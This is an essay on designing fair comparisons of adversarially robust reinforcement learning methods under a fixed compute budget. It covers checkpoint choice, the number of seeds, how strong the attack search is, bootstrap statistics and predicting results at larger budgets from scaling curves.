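The choice of checkpoint made a large difference in image classification. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that, late in adversarial training, networks kept improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images, a pattern known as robust overfitting. Stopping ordinary adversarial training early was enough to match the gains that most newer methods had claimed over it, so some of those gains could have come from the choice of checkpoint.

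An agent in a simulator keeps collecting new experience, so it has no fixed set of images to memorise, but it can overfit to the adversary it trains against. On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues saw a PA-ATLA agent that had learned to hop on one leg. It still earned a high return under attack, but they suggest this gait may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker. Their WocaR agent, which trained without a learned attacker, lowered its body instead.

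The best data on checkpoints come from Zhang and colleagues, who used the RS attack on one ATLA run per task at five points in training. On Hopper, the policy scored 3,181 under attack after 80 percent of training and 2,244 at the end. The 937-point drop is more than seven times its standard error over the test episodes, so variation between episodes is very unlikely to explain it alone.

This drop is large enough to change a ranking. In the full-budget results of Liang and colleagues, ATLA's final score under RS on Hopper is 2,244, compared with 3,002 for PA-ATLA and 3,277 for WocaR. With the earlier checkpoint, ATLA would be ahead of PA-ATLA and 96 points behind WocaR, though PA-ATLA and WocaR may also have had better checkpoints before the end.

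The other tasks show little sign of robust overfitting. On Walker2d and Ant, the final checkpoint is the best of the five. On HalfCheetah, the 60 percent checkpoint is better than the last by 105 points, a difference within the noise. With one run per task, Hopper's late drop looks more like the erratic progress common in reinforcement learning than a general decline.

Choosing a checkpoint by natural return can also select a much less robust policy. After only 20 percent of training on Hopper, the ATLA policy had a natural return of 3,440, higher than its final 3,291, but its score under RS was 716, less than a third of its final RS score.

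The disturbance schedule makes this mistake more likely. For Robust-SAC on HalfCheetah, Nakanishi and colleagues increase the disturbances used in the penalty until step 800,000, then hold them constant for the last 200,000 steps. A checkpoint saved before step 800,000 has therefore never been trained at the full disturbance size, even if its return without attacks is very good.

Choosing a checkpoint by its return under attack avoids this problem but creates the same bias as tuning, since testing five checkpoints gives the method five chances at a lucky score. Choosing the checkpoint with one set of attackers and reporting its score against another avoids most of this bias. Standard PPO should get the same number of checkpoints and the same selection rule, because its return also rises and falls during training.

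### How many runs, and which one to report

The same method with the same settings can produce a good policy with one seed and a poor one with another. What a paper reports then depends on whether it uses the mean, the median or the best run. Suppose two methods have the following worst-attack returns over five seeds:

| Method | Five runs | Mean | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 300, 3,000, 3,200, 3,500 | 2,040 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
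| B | 2,300, 2,400, 2,500, 2,600, 2,700 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,700 |

Method A has the better median and the better best run, while method B has the better mean. Someone who can train several agents and test them thoroughly might prefer A, but someone who can train only one would probably prefer B, because two of A's five runs fail.

Robust training may produce this kind of split more often. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) argues that training against the strongest adversary creates additional stationary points. These are policies that no small change improves, so training can get stuck there with a low return. If some seeds get stuck and others do not, a single median agent gives little idea of the risk that a run will get stuck. Reporting the best run would also help the robust method more than the standard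 one, because the expected gain from picking the best run grows with the spread between runs.

The best score tends to rise with the number of runs. By the calculation used for tuning, the best of six equally good runs is on average about 1.3 standard deviations too high, and the best of 21 about 1.9. The median doesn't tend to rise with more runs, though it is noisier with fewer. Zhang and colleagues report the median agent of 21, and Nakanishi and colleagues the median of eight.

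However, which agent is the median also depends on the test used to rank them. Zhang and colleagues attacked all 21 agents with random noise, MAD, RS and an attack that uses the agent's own value network, then ranked the agents by their lowest return over these four attacks. They ran the SA-RL search, which takes much more computation, only on the median agent. The search trained 100 to 200 adversaries per agent, so attacking all 21 would have required 2,100 to 4,200 adversaries for each method on each task.

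The disadvantage is that the middle agent under the four attacks that need less compute may be one of the best or worst under SA-RL. Running the full search on three or four agents from different parts of the ranking would test this with little compute. If the order stays roughly the same, the selected agent is probably typical, but if it changes a lot, the published score depends heavily on which agent was in the middle.

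### The search for attacks

The experimenters report the lowest return they find, so each additional attacker can only lower that figure or leave it unchanged. A policy that faces fewer attackers therefore tends to look more robust. Suppose two equally robust policies each have an average return of 2,500 against a trained attacker, with a standard deviation of 300 between attackers. The expected lowest return is about 2,040 with ten attackers and about 1,750 with 100, so the policy tested against ten appears almost 300 points better.

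A search with the wrong kinds of attack can do even more to flatter a policy. Li and colleagues tested a standard policy and one trained against strong adversaries on four MuJoCo tasks. The table below gives the lowest return found so far on Walker2d as attacks are added one at a time:

| Attacks tried | Standard policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4,628 | 1,815 |
| + attack through the value network | 4,584 | 1,815 |
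| + MAD | 4,507 | 1,815 |
| + RS | 1,062 | 1,360 |
| + SA-RL | 719 | 1,270 |
| + PA-AD | 336 | 1,270 |

If testing stops after MAD, the standard policy scores more than twice as high under attack as the robust one. Adding RS puts the robust policy ahead, and adding the learned attackers widens its lead. The most damaging attack on the standard policy is SA-RL on Hopper and HalfCheetah and PA-AD on Walker2d and Ant. Without SA-RL, the standard policy's reported score on Hopper would have been 756 instead of 79.

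The algorithm used to train the attacker can matter as much as the type of attack. Nakanishi and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with both PPO and SAC. Against attackers trained with PPO, their Robust-PPO agent on Walker2d scored 4,101 and 3,967, close to the 4,323 it scored without an attack. Against attackers trained with SAC, it scored 293 and 281.

An average of 281 with a standard deviation of 898 over 20 episodes is what one would expect if the walker fell almost at once in 19 episodes and walked normally in one. An average of 3,967 with a standard deviation of 889 fits one fall and 19 normal episodes. The weakness was always there, but the PPO-trained attackers seldom managed to exploit it.

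Having too few attackers doesn't fully explain this, because Nakanishi and colleagues made about 70 training runs with PPO to find the strongest attacker for each agent. One possible explanation is that a smoothed policy barely reacts to most disturbances, so an attacker gets almost the same reward whatever it tries. SAC can keep learning from the rare episodes in which the agent falls, whereas PPO soon discards them. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

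Adding the SAC-trained attackers completely changes the ranking of PPO-based methods on Walker2d:

| Method | Lowest return without SAC-trained attackers | Lowest return with them |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-PPO | 3,967 | 281 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,791 | 3,791 |
| ATLA-PPO | 3,284 | 2,359 |
| PPO | 1,961 | 540 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 1,765 | 1,625 |

Robust-PPO falls from first place to last, below even standard PPO, without any change in training. But SAC does not always make the better attacker. On Hopper, Robust-PPO's lowest score is 3,278 against SAC-trained attackers and 1,528 against PPO-trained ones. A search using only one of the two algorithms would therefore have missed a serious weakness on one of these tasks.

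The search for the strongest attack can also differ between agents even when the number of attackers is equal. When Zhang and colleagues attacked an ATLA agent, they tried learning rates between 0.3 and 3 times those of the adversary it had trained with. For agents trained without an adversary, they used the same multiples of the agent's own learning rates. On Hopper, the learning rates for the attacker's policy therefore ran from 0.00009 to 0.0009 against PPO and from 0.0009 to 0.009 against ATLA with the SA penalty, so the ranges shared only one endpoint. Adapting the search to each agent is reasonable, because the goal is to find the strongest attack on that agent. Still, trying both ranges on both agents would show whether one of them had an easier test.

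Some attacks apply to only one kind of agent. SAC has a network that estimates the value of each action, and an attacker can use its gradient to find observations that provoke bad actions. PPO has no such network, so Nakanishi and colleagues attack it through its estimate of the state's value instead. On Ant, the attack through action values lowers VALT-SOFT's score to 2,757, while the four kinds of learned attacker lower it only to between 3,684 and 5,152. Without this attack, VALT-SOFT's lowest score would be 3,088, much closer to Robust-PPO's 3,196. Part of Robust-PPO's lead on Ant may therefore come from the lack of an equivalent attack on PPO.

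One way to judge whether a search is large enough is to extend it and see whether the score still falls. On Atari video games, Liang and colleagues increased a gradient-based attack from 10 steps to 50 and found that the robust agents' returns did not fall further. This suggests that 10 steps were enough for that attack, but other attacks may do more damage. On the same games, they found that the learned PA-AD attack usually harmed the robust agents much more.

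Large searches also bias the result, because picking the attacker with the lowest measured return tends to underestimate the policy's return. If the standard deviation between episodes is 600, the average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 85. Among 100 equally strong attackers, the lowest measured average will then be about 210 points too low by chance. The error is larger for policies whose returns vary more between episodes, so it does not cancel out when experimenters compare methods. Testing the strongest attacker again on new episodes removes most of this bias and takes very little computation compared with training the attackers.

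Training the attackers can easily take more computation than training the agent. In the Atari experiments, each PA-AD attacker trained for 5 million frames and each agent for 6 million, so two attackers together used more frames than one agent. If 100 attackers on a MuJoCo task each trained for 1 million steps, they would use 100 million steps in total, 50 times as many as a standard PPO run of 2 million.

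## How should a comparison be designed when compute is fixed?

Searching for attackers can take more compute than training, so a team with a fixed compute budget has to divide it among methods, seeds, training lengths and attacks before the first run.

### Planning the runs

A comparison should match runs on whichever resource is scarce, and the limit on that resource should cover tuning, training and the search for attacks together. Otherwise a team can use all of it on training and have none left to test the resulting policies.

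Before training, the experimenters write down what the disturbances change, how large they are, which attacks to try, and how many attackers each policy will face. If they decide any of this after seeing the scores, they can choose, even without meaning to, a test that favors the method they prefer.

Experimenters then choose several training budgets, because a single budget gives only one ranking and cannot show where it might change. Doubling from one budget to the next works well, since returns usually rise quickly at first and slowly later. Runs of 1.25, 2.5 and 5 million steps total 8.75 million, only 75 percent more than the longest run alone. If there is room for only two budgets, the most useful pair is the length that users have the compute to run and a length at which the slowest method's returns have levelled off.

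Each budget should get its own rescheduled run, unless the question is what happens when a long job stops early.

The team can calculate how long the whole plan will take by measuring the time per step in a short pilot of each method on the actual machine. In the real runs, it helps to train one seed of every method before starting a second seed of any. That way, if time runs out, all the methods have the same number of runs, and a slow week on a shared machine affects them all.

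The program should log the agent's steps, the adversary's steps, the gradient updates and the elapsed time, so that anyone can replot the results against a different resource without retraining. The experimenters should measure natural return and worst-attack return at every compute budget, using the same attacks throughout.

### Budget curves, thresholds and crossing points

Let R_{A,i}(b) be the return of run i of method A after a training budget b. It can be the natural or the worst-attack return, as long as the two stay separate. With n runs, the average is

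$$\bar R_A(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_{A,i}(b),$$

and the lead of method A over method B at that budget is

$$D(b)=\bar R_A(b)-\bar R_B(b).$$

Someone who needs a policy of a certain quality may care more about the cost of reaching a threshold return ρ:

$$C_A(\rho)=\min\{b:\ \bar R_A(b)\ge\rho\}.$$

In the published Walker2d results under the SA-RL attack, SA-PPO scores 2,908 after 2 million steps, while ATLA scores 2,092 after 2 million and 3,663 after 5 million. Linear interpolation between ATLA's two scores gives 2,908 at about 3.6 million steps. Liang and colleagues describe training times on Walker2d as extremely similar to those on Hopper, so ATLA would take about 4.0 hours to match the score SA-PPO reaches in 3.0. This estimate is rough because each score comes from one policy and ATLA's curve is unlikely to be straight.

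A noisy curve can also reach the threshold once and then fall back. Requiring the return to stay above ρ at two consecutive checkpoints rules out most of these cases.

If method A is behind at one budget and ahead at a larger one, the curves cross somewhere in between. Suppose the lead is D₁ at budget b₁ and D₂ at b₂, with opposite signs. A straight line between them gives the crossing point

$$b^{*}=b_1+(b_2-b_1)\,\frac{D_1}{D_1-D_2}.$$

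For example, a robust method that trails by 400 points after 2 hours and leads by 800 after 5 hours overtakes at about 3 hours. A team should therefore use the robust method if it has 5 hours, but not if it has 2. The crossing points for natural and worst-attack return will usually differ. The robust method may overtake early under attack and never catch up in the undisturbed environment.

### How sure can one be with a few seeds?

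Averages can hide how often a method wins. The probability that a new run of A beats a new run of B can be estimated by comparing every run of A with every run of B:

$$\hat P(A>B)=\frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i=1}^{n_A}\sum_{j=1}^{n_B}\left(\mathbf 1[A_i>B_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[A_i=B_j]\right).$$

The symbol **1** equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise, and a tie counts as half a win. In the earlier example, method A's five runs scored 200, 300, 3,000, 3,200 and 3,500, and method B's five scored between 2,300 and 2,700. Each of A's three best runs beats all five of B's, which makes 15 wins in 25 pairs, or 60 percent. A randomly chosen run of A is therefore more likely than not to beat a randomly chosen run of B, although A's mean is 460 points lower.

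The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest and k equal to n/4 rounded down,

$$\text{IQM}=\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k}x_{(i)}.$$

With five runs, the interquartile mean averages the middle three, which gives 2,167 for method A and 2,500 for method B. It is less sensitive to one lucky or unlucky run than the mean is, and it uses more of the data than the median does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) is a common reference for its use in reinforcement learning.

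The interquartile mean (IQM) can hide failed runs, which matter most in a comparison of robust methods. If a method fails completely in one run out of five, the IQM drops that run, so the score does not reflect the failure. The comparison should therefore report the number of failed runs alongside the IQM.

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on which runs the experimenters happened to get. The program draws five runs at random from A's five, putting each one back before the next draw, so a run can appear more than once or not at all. It does the same for B and calculates the difference between the two averages. After several thousand repetitions, it drops the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the differences, and the remaining range is the 95 percent interval. For the two methods above, the interval is roughly −1,700 to 800 points. This range includes zero, so five runs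 of each method are too few to tell which has the higher mean.

When there are several tasks, a stratified bootstrap resamples runs separately within each task, so every task keeps its number of runs. With or without stratification, the bootstrap must resample whole training runs rather than test episodes, or the confidence interval will be much too narrow.

The bootstrap also works poorly with very few runs. With three runs, one resample in nine consists of the same run three times, and the interval for a method's average cannot extend beyond the best and worst observed scores. Reporting all three scores is better than relying on such an interval.

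The same procedure works for a crossing point. The program redraws the runs, recalculates both curves and notes where they cross. If many of the redrawn curves never cross, the experimenters can't locate a crossing point from the data and should report the range of budgets over which the order is unclear.

### VIGOR's thresholds and hourly checkpoints

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these summaries for one robust method. The paper trains agents to control simulated robots from camera images, then tests them with colors, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions absent from training. The method builds on the planning method TD-MPC2. It blends half of the training images with unrelated photographs and trains the model so that the photographs do not change its predictions.

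The researchers trained ten seeds of VIGOR and eight other methods. To measure learning speed, they counted the episodes each method needed to reach 25, 50 and 75 percent of TD-MPC2's final return, without any visual changes. These are the averages for three of the methods on six control tasks:

| Threshold | Dr. G | DreamerV3 | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 415 | 437 | 395 |
| 50 percent | 540 | 550 | 412 |
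| 75 percent | 617 | 553 | 422 |

Dr. G, a robust method, and DreamerV3, a standard one, both descend from the same earlier algorithm. Dr. G reaches the two lower thresholds sooner, but DreamerV3 reaches the highest one sooner. A paper that reported only one threshold could therefore have favored either method, depending on which threshold it chose.

An agent that never reached a threshold was recorded as taking 1,000 episodes on these tasks and 2,000 on four robot-arm tasks. One method, HRSSM, averages exactly 2,000 on the arm tasks at every threshold, so it apparently never got even a quarter of the way. A failed agent would need at least the maximum number of episodes to reach the threshold, and might never reach it, so these averages are too low for methods that often fail. Reporting the share of runs that reached each threshold would solve the problem.

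Park and colleagues also compared VIGOR with TD-MPC2 by elapsed time, on the same model of graphics card and with the same settings. They report the difference in IQM at every hour for a day, after scaling the scores so that tasks are comparable:

| Hours of training | TD-MPC2's lead over VIGOR |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 0.12 |

The two curves are nearly identical when plotted against environment steps, so standard training leads at a given time because VIGOR takes longer per step. Most of that extra time goes to preparing the altered images. Plotting performance against training time shows how far VIGOR trails at any deadline up to a day, which a single total training time would not show.

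"Modest" describes the overhead better in the later hours than in the early ones. The gap is large at 3 hours, at 0.37. It is down to 0.06 at 14 hours but back up to 0.12 at 24 hours. The hourly table has no uncertainty intervals, so some of this movement may be noise.

More importantly, the hourly scores come from training without visual changes, where a robust method has little to gain. A second table with scores under visual changes at the same hours would show when VIGOR overtakes TD-MPC2 at handling those changes, which is what it was designed to do. Some indirect evidence suggests that this happens early. After 100,000 gradient updates, a tenth of the usual number, VIGOR already has the best scores under visual changes. TD-MPC2 has the lowest average of all nine methods even after 1 million updates, so longer training does not seem to make it robust.

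The choice of average can change which method ranks first. On the four arm tasks, Dr. G has a higher mean final score than DrQ-v2, a standard method (54.0 against 41.0), but a lower IQM (3.6 against 15.7). Most of Dr. G's return comes from inserting a peg into a hole, where it averages 200.8, compared with 13.2 or less on each of the other tasks. The peg task supplies a quarter of Dr. G's scores and nearly all of the high ones, so the IQM probably discards most of that task's scores. Scaling the returns within each task before combining them would keep one task from dominating the mean or disappearing from the IQM.

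VIGOR's mean on the six control tasks is 777.6, with a 95 percent interval from 773.6 to 781.5. Ten seeds on six tasks make 60 training runs. If the program that computed the interval sampled whole runs, the standard deviation between runs on the same task would have to be only about 16 points for the interval to be this narrow. That is possible when each run's score averages many tests, but the interval could also be narrow because the program treated tests of the same policy as independent. Stating whether the program sampled runs or individual tests would resolve the ambiguity.

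### Can short runs predict long ones?

If short training runs could predict the results of long ones, a team could compare methods at compute budgets larger than its own. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to make such predictions for language models that learn to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

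Every 100 training steps, they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted a curve that rises and levels off:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A describes how good the method eventually gets, and B and C_mid how efficiently it gets there.

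Suppose two methods both start at 0.20 and have B = 1. One has A = 0.50 and C_mid = 1,000 hours, and the other has A = 0.60 and C_mid = 3,000 hours.

| Compute | Faster method, A = 0.50 | Slower method, A = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 hours | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20,000 hours | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The curves cross at 5,000 hours. A team that stopped at 1,000 would prefer the faster method unless it fitted both curves well enough to see that the slower one would eventually perform better.

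Khatri and colleagues found that small batches of problems looked better at low compute, but larger batches overtook them as compute increased. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised final performance. Other changes mainly affected how fast the model improved. For example, one way of keeping the processors busy used much less compute than the usual method to reach about the same final performance.

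A change can affect different parameters depending on the rest of the method. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in the basic version, but removing it from ScaleRL, a recipe combining the researchers' best choices, made little difference to the same model.

The ScaleRL study tested its predictions by fitting the curve to the first 8,000 hours of a run and comparing it with the result at 16,000. In the largest test, the curve was fitted up to 50,000 hours and the run continued to 100,000. The predictions were close in both cases. The fits excluded roughly the first 1,500 hours because the earliest scores made them unstable. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave a margin of about 0.02 on A, the final level of the curve, so a smaller difference in A between two methods would mean little.

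All these tests extend the curve to about twice the fitted compute. Going much further is riskier, as the faster method in the table shows. Between 500 and 2,000 hours, its curve is almost indistinguishable from a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C)=0.35+0.075\,\ln(C/1000).$$

The line and the curve differ by about 0.002 at both ends of that range. At 4,000 hours, the line predicts 0.454 and the curve 0.440, a difference still within the margin of 0.02. At 20,000 hours, they predict 0.575 and 0.486. A good fit to the short runs would therefore not show whether the method was about to level off.

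Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both the straight line and the levelling curve to the first 200 training steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both forms fitted the early data very well. Afterwards, a model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the curve predicted. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning tests. They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, both forms approximate the same learning process over a limited range, so neither can be trusted much far outside it.

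### Would the curve work for worst-attack return?

Neither study tested returns under attack, and the method would work for them only under several conditions. One is that the average worst-attack return rises fairly smoothly, because the fitted curve can only rise. Returns in single runs often don't rise smoothly. For example, a curve fitted to the first four checkpoints of ATLA's run on Hopper would have missed the late drop in its return under the RS attack. Averaging over seeds would smooth the data but require several runs for every curve.

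The attack also has to be equally strong at every checkpoint. If the experimenters train 100 attackers against the last policy but only five against each earlier one, the early scores will be too high and the fitted curve too flat. Searching equally hard at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, since attacking the policy every 20 iterations, as Liang and colleagues did, requires nearly 50 searches in a run of 976 iterations.

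If the disturbances grow on a schedule, a policy's score may jump once they reach full size. The fit should then use only checkpoints from after that point, or separate runs that each complete their own schedule.

Three budgets are also too few to test a prediction for, say, 20 hours. The curve has three unknowns even when R₀ is known, so it can often fit the results at three budgets exactly, whether or not it describes the method. Three budgets are still enough to show that the ranking of two methods reverses between, say, 2 and 5 hours.

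Finally, Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to scores on the same kind of problems used in training. Robustness tests often use attacks or physics that differ from those in training, so they are more like the coding and planning tests of Cheng and colleagues, where predictions were less reliable. A team can check its curve by fitting it to results at small budgets, predicting the score at the largest budget it can run, and then doing that run. If the prediction fails, the curve is not a sound basis for ranking methods at a still larger budget.

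### What 60 hours can buy

Suppose a team has 60 hours on one graphics card of the type Liang and colleagues used, and wants to find out which of five robust methods works best on Hopper. The published runs last between 2.3 hours (WocaR) and 5.6 hours (ATLA). One run of each method takes 19.3 hours in total, so five seeds of each would take 96.5 hours, which is more than the team has.

If every run gets 2.3 hours instead, five seeds take 5 × 5 × 2.3 = 57.5 hours. Training every method for 2 million steps would take about 56 hours. Both fit within the compute limit, so the comparison can match methods by time or by steps, depending on which resource matters to the user.

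Neither plan includes standard PPO. Its speed on this card is unknown, but under a time limit each run takes 2.3 hours whatever the method. Five more runs would take 11.5 hours and bring the total to 69 hours, so the team would have to give up seeds, methods or training time.

| Plan | Training | Left of 60 hours | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five robust methods, published lengths, 5 seeds | 96.5 h | None | Does not fit |
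| Five robust methods, published lengths, 3 seeds | 57.9 h | 2.1 h | Large differences between the methods as published |
| Five robust methods, 2.3 h each, 5 seeds | 57.5 h | 2.5 h | Which robust method does best after 2.3 hours |
| The same plus PPO, 4 seeds | 55.2 h | 4.8 h | Whether the robust methods beat PPO after 2.3 hours |
| The same plus PPO, 3 seeds | 41.4 h | 18.6 h | The same with fewer runs and more attacks |
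| PPO and ATLA, 2.3 h and 5.6 h, 3 seeds | 47.4 h | 12.6 h | Whether the order of these two changes with training time |

If each method is trained for its published length with three seeds, a win for ATLA may be due to its longer training. Three seeds are also too few to rule out chance. If two methods are equally good, the probability that one method's runs all beat the other's is 10 percent with three seeds each, 2.9 percent with four and 0.8 percent with five. Five methods form ten pairs, so even if all five were equally good, about one pair on average would separate completely with three seeds.

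With five seeds and 2.3 hours per run, that risk is much smaller and every method has the same training time. However, the result doesn't show which method would perform best with longer training, or whether any of them is worth using instead of PPO. This design also requires new schedules for the methods that normally train longer, and the budget has to include time for testing them.

The leftover hours limit what the team can conclude about worst-attack return. Random noise and MAD need no trained attacker, so testing 25 policies for 50 episodes each without disturbance, with noise and with MAD takes at most 3.75 million steps, or about an hour at 1 millisecond per step. But if each learned attacker takes half an hour to train, the search by Liang and colleagues, which uses 100 attackers for each of two learned attacks, would take 100 hours for a single policy. The 2.5 hours left in the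 plan with five seeds are enough to train five attackers, but only if the team skips the other tests.

That plan therefore supports a claim about natural return and mild disturbances, such as "WocaR did best under MAD after 2.3 hours", but not one about the worst case. On Hopper, for example, the full-budget ATLA policy scores 2,814 under MAD but only 1,232 under PA-AD.

The plan with PPO and three seeds leaves 18.6 hours, enough to train 37 attackers, or two for each of its 18 policies. Two is few, but this tests every policy against a learned attack. The team could instead choose the middle policy of each method and train six attackers against it. This searches harder for the worst attack on each chosen policy, but doesn't show how much worst-attack return varies between seeds.

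The plan with only PPO and ATLA is the best use of the 60 hours if the question is whether adversarial training is worth its extra compute. It gives PPO as much time as ATLA at both budgets, which most published comparisons don't do. If PPO leads at 2.3 hours and ATLA at 5.6, the team has evidence that the ranking reverses somewhere between the two budgets. However, the team learns nothing about the other four methods, and with three seeds only a large difference would be convincing.

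The networks in these tasks are small, so several runs may fit on one card at once, which could bring a larger plan within the compute limit. Runs that share a card slow each other down, so every method would need to share cards to the same degree for the times to be comparable. A pilot of an hour or two would show whether sharing saves time.

### What to report

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Limit | The scarce resource, the total available, the hardware, and how much went to tuning, training and attacks |
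| Training budgets | Every length tried, and whether short runs had their own schedules or were cut from longer ones |
| Steps and time | Agent's steps, adversary's steps, gradient updates and elapsed time for each method |
| Disturbances | Type, size, attacks tried and number of attackers per policy |
| Scores | Natural and worst-attack return of every run at every budget |
| Comparison | Difference in return with an interval over runs, chance that one method beats the other, and any crossing point |
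| Failures | Runs that crashed, learned nothing or never reached the threshold |
| Predictions | Budgets used for the fit, and a larger budget that tested it |
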